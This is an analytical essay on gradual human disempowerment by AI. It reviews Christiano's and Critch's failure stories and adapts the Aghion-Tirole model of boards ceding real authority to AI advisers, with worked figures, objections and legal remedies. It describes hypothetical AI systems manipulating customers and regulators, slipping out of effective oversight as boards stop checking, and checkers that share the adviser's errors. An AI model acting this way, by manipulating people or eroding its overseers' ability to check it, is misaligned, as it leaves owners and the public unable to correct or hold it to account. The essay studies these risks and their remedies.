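Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, and that these goals will diverge from what people want. He predicted that companies will pursue profit as a stand-in for value to customers, and that eventually the best way to raise profit will be to manipulate customers and capture regulators. Investors will still own the shares, but their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect on the world.

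The bakery's safety monitor shows how this could start. A reduction in alerts reaching the board is much easier to measure than a reduction in hazards. Christiano expected people to fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures, until the systems became too complex for them to do so. His story assumes that developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want, but Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could happen even without a failure that severe.

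*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which software firms sell "management assistants", and managers find that these tools can do almost all of their jobs. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, in what Critch calls a production web, until they no longer need anything from companies outside it. Their "concerned and overwhelmed" board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

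Critch argues that the order of events hardly matters. In one version of his story managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do, but both versions end the same way because competition drives them. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off. Fixing one company's AI would therefore achieve little unless something also reduced the competitive pressure.

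The ending is the least convincing part, because a fully automated company could trade in the production web and still serve its shareholders, who also need farmland and oxygen. Critch needs to explain why those shareholders, or the directors they elect, would fail to notice the problem or be unable to act on it. An economic model written long before today's AI provides part of the explanation.

### Why a sensible board checks less

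Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked when a superior with the right to decide effectively leaves the decision to a subordinate. One of their examples is a board and its managers. The board will choose for itself if it knows the facts, but otherwise it will usually approve whatever the managers propose, because picking something else blindly would probably be worse. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it, which is close to what happened at Centro.

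The model works as follows, with an AI adviser in the managers' place. The best available project is worth 1 to the board. The board learns the facts itself with probability *E*, and this costs it *E*²/2 in time and effort, so each further increase in *E* costs more than the last. If the board does not learn them, the adviser knows the facts with probability *e*, and the board accepts its proposal. That proposal is worth a fraction *a* of the best project on average. If neither knows, the board does nothing and gets zero. The board's expected payoff is therefore:

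*E* + (1 − *E*)*ae* − *E*²/2

If the board raises *E* slightly, it more often gets 1 instead of the *ae* it would expect from the adviser. The gain per unit of *E* is 1 − *ae*, and the cost per unit is *E*. The board does best where the two are equal, which gives:

*E* = 1 − *ae*

Substituting this into the payoff gives (1 + (*ae*)²)/2. The board checks less when the adviser knows more or when the adviser's proposals suit the board better. Aghion and Tirole allow other cost functions, but the board still checks less for the same reason.

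| | Adviser knows the facts (*e*) | Value of its proposals (*a*) | Board checks | Adviser settles | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adviser | 50% | 0.8 | 60% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Better adviser | 95% | 0.9 | 14.5% | 81% | 0.87 |
| Better adviser that the board misjudges | 95% | 0.5, though the board believes 0.9 | 14.5% | 81% | 0.54 |

In the remaining decisions, nobody knows the facts and nothing happens. When the better adviser arrives, the board gives up most of its real authority and is much better off. Nobody has been lazy, and the adviser has not deceived anyone. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people can lose influence through a series of reasonable decisions.

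The third row shows the danger that the proposals become less valuable without the board noticing. Their value might fall because the supplier updated the system or because managers learned which documents would sway it. If the board does not notice, it gets 0.54, less than it got from the early adviser. If it did notice, it would check 52.5% of the time and get 0.61, still more than it got from the early adviser. The loss relative to the early adviser therefore comes from the board's mistaken trust, since even a capable adviser with poor aims can be useful to a board that knows those aims are poor.

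The board could easily miss the change. In a simple version of the model, *a* is the probability that the adviser and the board prefer the same project. The board overrules the adviser when both know the facts but prefer different projects.

| Out of 100 decisions | Board and adviser both know the facts | Board overrules the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Early adviser | 30 | 6 |
| Better adviser | 14 | 1 |
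| Better adviser that the board misjudges | 14 | 7 |

A chair who remembered overruling the early adviser in about six of every hundred decisions might find seven normal. The warning sign is that the board now disagrees with half of the proposals it can judge, up from a fifth. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority. Boards that try this with AI should also count the decisions they checked, because the number of overrulings means little without that count.

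### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the cost of checking stays the same, but directors and staff who rarely analyse a purchase themselves will probably get worse at it. Suppose that lack of practice doubles this cost, and the board then discovers that *a* is really 0.5. Even if it adjusts perfectly, it gets only 0.54. Dismissing the adviser and doing all the work itself would now give it 0.25, compared with 0.5 when its skills were fresh. This illustrates, on a small scale, the claim that delegation is hard to reverse.

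The calculation also uses averages, and its worst outcome for a board that follows the adviser is gaining nothing. A real board that follows bad advice may bankrupt the company or approve something that kills a customer. Even a rare disaster like this could justify much more checking than the formula indicates. The board's payoff also excludes the customer's loss.

Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior is more likely to approve a proposal without much investigation when the proposal will soon be out of date. If automated rivals leave directors less time to accept a deal, directors will check less, even if their adviser is no better than before. This connects the model to the competitive pressure Critch describes.

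In their full model, managers also put less work into finding good projects if they expect their superiors to overrule them, so a board can benefit from checking managers somewhat less. An AI adviser presumably prepares a paper just as thoroughly after directors have checked the last one. A board therefore loses less by checking an AI adviser than by checking an equally reliable manager, and should probably check the AI more.

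### Owners keep the profits and the right to dismiss

The best-developed case against the argument is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they will still own the companies. All income goes to these owners if AI systems earn nothing, and governments can tax anything AI systems do earn. A few people would probably become extremely powerful, and Davidson sees no good argument that they would lose power too. They could ask a truthful AI system whether they were losing control, and would have every reason to listen to the answer.

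In rough notes, Davidson guesses that complete disempowerment of everyone, despite AI faithfully serving its users, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. The notes also describe a scenario that Davidson found more convincing than expected, in which many developers sell slightly untrustworthy AI that gives its users an edge over other people. Users then adopt beliefs that justify relying on it, and people who refuse to use it control less and less of the economy.

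Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the point about ownership, citing the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts that owning capital will protect people. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave two historical parallels in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and that kings once had absolute power but ended up as figureheads.

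These examples show that owners can lose their position without anyone confiscating their property. But in both cases power passed to other people, from aristocrats to factory owners and from kings to parliaments. The aristocrats also held the wrong asset, land, whereas an index fund investor today owns a small part of most large listed companies, including many that will profit from AI. The examples therefore support Davidson's prediction of concentrated power at least as well as they support the disempowerment of everyone.

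The right to dismiss is useful only to an owner who notices a problem and has something better to switch to. In the model, a board with a bad adviser gets 0.54, so even with its skills intact it would do worse if it dismissed the adviser and did the work itself. Replacing the adviser with a better system would solve the problem, unless the new system had the same flaw. Shareholders have less direct access to the facts than directors do, and some now also use AI summaries when they vote.

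### Companies have always delegated

In 1997, Aghion and Tirole took for granted that shareholders had limited control over boards, that top executives might dominate them, and that executives often rubber-stamped their divisions' projects. Companies nonetheless served their owners reasonably well, and on this view AI only adds one more subordinate to a long chain of delegation.

One reply draws on *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which argues that managers and subordinates rely on a shared understanding of what matters, which staff pick up through training and daily contact. The bakery, for example, never had to tell its human buyers to avoid a cheap supplier with a history of food poisoning. A manager can also ask a subordinate whether she sees why something is important, and correct her if she doesn't. With an AI agent, the company has to spell out what matters and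 why in advance, in a form that people can inspect later.

This difference may shrink, because current language models know a lot about food poisoning and can answer questions about their instructions. Still, the bakery cannot assume that the agent will do what its answers describe. The bakery has years of evidence about how its buyers behave after they say they have understood, but a new version of a model may behave differently from the last.

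The number of subordinates will probably matter more. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the management idea of a span of control, the limit on how many people one manager can supervise, to the question of how many AI agents a person can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. A head of purchasing who supervises eight buyers can talk to each one every week. If she supervises 800 agents, she has to rely on other software to flag the ones that need attention.

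An AI adviser's influence can also grow after the board approves its use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can only talk, and concludes that it gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. An initial test may correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but later answers change how much the user trusts the system, and therefore how much harm the next answer can do. Human advisers also gain trust this way, but a consultant's contract usually ends, while an AI adviser may attend every meeting for years.

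### When AI makes checking cheaper

Delegation might be less of a problem if AI also helped directors to check, for example by searching old board papers. If this halved the effort of checking, the board with the better adviser would check 29% of the time instead of 14.5%. The adviser would still settle 67% of decisions, and the effort would have to fall by about three-quarters to bring checking back to 60%.

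But even the halved cost gives the board valuable protection. If *a* is secretly 0.5, the board now gets 0.61 instead of 0.54, so it is better off than it was with the early adviser. This objection weakens the case for alarm about individual companies more than the others do, because it shows that the same technology can make boards both more dependent and better protected.

The protection requires a checker that does not share the adviser's mistakes. Suppose the bakery's adviser values a rival by wrongly assuming that a supermarket contract will continue, and a second system from the same supplier reviews the valuation using the same summary of the contract. If the second system repeats the mistake, the directors will think they have checked the facts when they have not. A better check would start from the contract itself and be done by a different model, or by a person who had not seen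 the first answer.

Someone also has to want the check. Managers who benefit from a weak adviser may not buy a tool that would expose it, and a director may not ask for one if the company has been doing well. Davidson's truthful AI system would help the bakery's directors only if they asked whether the company still served its shareholders, and at most meetings they would have no particular reason to ask.

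### What the law can protect

The law already prevents companies from automating everything. Delaware requires human directors, and Australian directors must read and understand the accounts before approving them. Kulveit and colleagues support further rules, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions, but regard them as stopgaps.

Such rules protect formal authority better than real authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, says human approval means something only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise it risks becoming ceremonial. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that data-protection and AI laws rely heavily on human oversight, and describes an experiment in which people saw an algorithm's score before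 deciding. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

Competition between countries could also weaken the rules. In one version of Critch's story, some governments loosen their regulation to attract automated companies, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. But food-safety law survives even though it is expensive, largely because a bakery has to obey the rules of the place where it sells its bread, wherever its head office is.

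A company can choose which state's rules about boards apply to it by choosing where to incorporate, and American states compete for the incorporation fees. If Delaware required careful human oversight and another state did not, a bakery chain could reincorporate in the other state without closing any shops. Governments could make the oversight duty harder to avoid by applying it to every company that sells in their market or lists on their stock exchange.

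### Losing accountability without losing control

The disempowerment argument is about whether people can still control what a company does. People can lose that control while someone still has to answer for the company's actions, or keep it when no one has to answer for them.

| | Someone must answer | Nobody has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control** | Directors check an AI valuation, change it and defend the purchase to shareholders | An owner secretly tunes the system to favour his own projects and blames the software |
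| **People lose control** | Directors approve figures they cannot assess, and a court holds them liable | An AI agent makes a harmful decision that no human understood, and the law reaches neither its owner nor its supplier |

Davidson's prediction belongs in the top right of the table. If a handful of owners directed the economy through obedient AI, people would still be in control, but staff, customers and small shareholders would have few ways to make those owners explain themselves. Davidson's objection should therefore be much less reassuring to someone who cares about accountability than to someone who fears only that humanity will lose control.

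*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which managers answer for decisions that someone else helped shape. A supplier trains its model to follow certain values before selling access to it, and the customer can change the model's instructions but not its training. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, calls this stacked delegation because the company delegates to a system whose limits the supplier controls.

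Park tested four models on 20 business choices with two options each, varying the circumstances to see whether the models' recommendations would change. After this training, Meta's Llama was much less able to change its recommendation than before. The commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. In a second study, the training also changed how Llama ranked the interests of the groups affected by a decision.

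A strong default is especially hard to shift. Park uses a standard measure of the distance between probabilities to calculate how far a model's behaviour must move before it is equally likely to recommend either of two options. A model that favours one option in 99 of 100 neutral trials must move about three times as far as one that favours it in 90.

For the bakery, this could mean that an AI adviser keeps recommending against closing a shop, whatever the directors tell it about the chain's finances. The directors still control that decision because they can ignore the advice. The risk is greater when they do not know that the supplier's training favours one side, because they may mistake the system's preference for a neutral judgement. But a board should want some rigidity, such as a system that refuses to hide a positive peanut test however hard the factory manager presses it.

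The law can widen or narrow the gap between accountability and control. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among lawyers that liability should follow real authority, so directors who oversee fewer activities, and can therefore know more about each, should be more liable. This seems fair to an overloaded director, but applied to AI it would let a board reduce its liability by delegating more decisions and understanding fewer of them.

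Holding directors liable regardless of how much they delegated would lead them to check more often. Suppose the board with the better adviser must pay a penalty of 1, the full value of the best project, whenever it follows the adviser's recommendation and it is wrong. In the simple version of the model, the board would then check 24% of the time instead of 14.5%. But that increase depends on directors paying the penalty themselves, which exculpation and insurance spare most American directors from doing. Even a director who did pay could not check a system if its supplier would not let her see how it worked.
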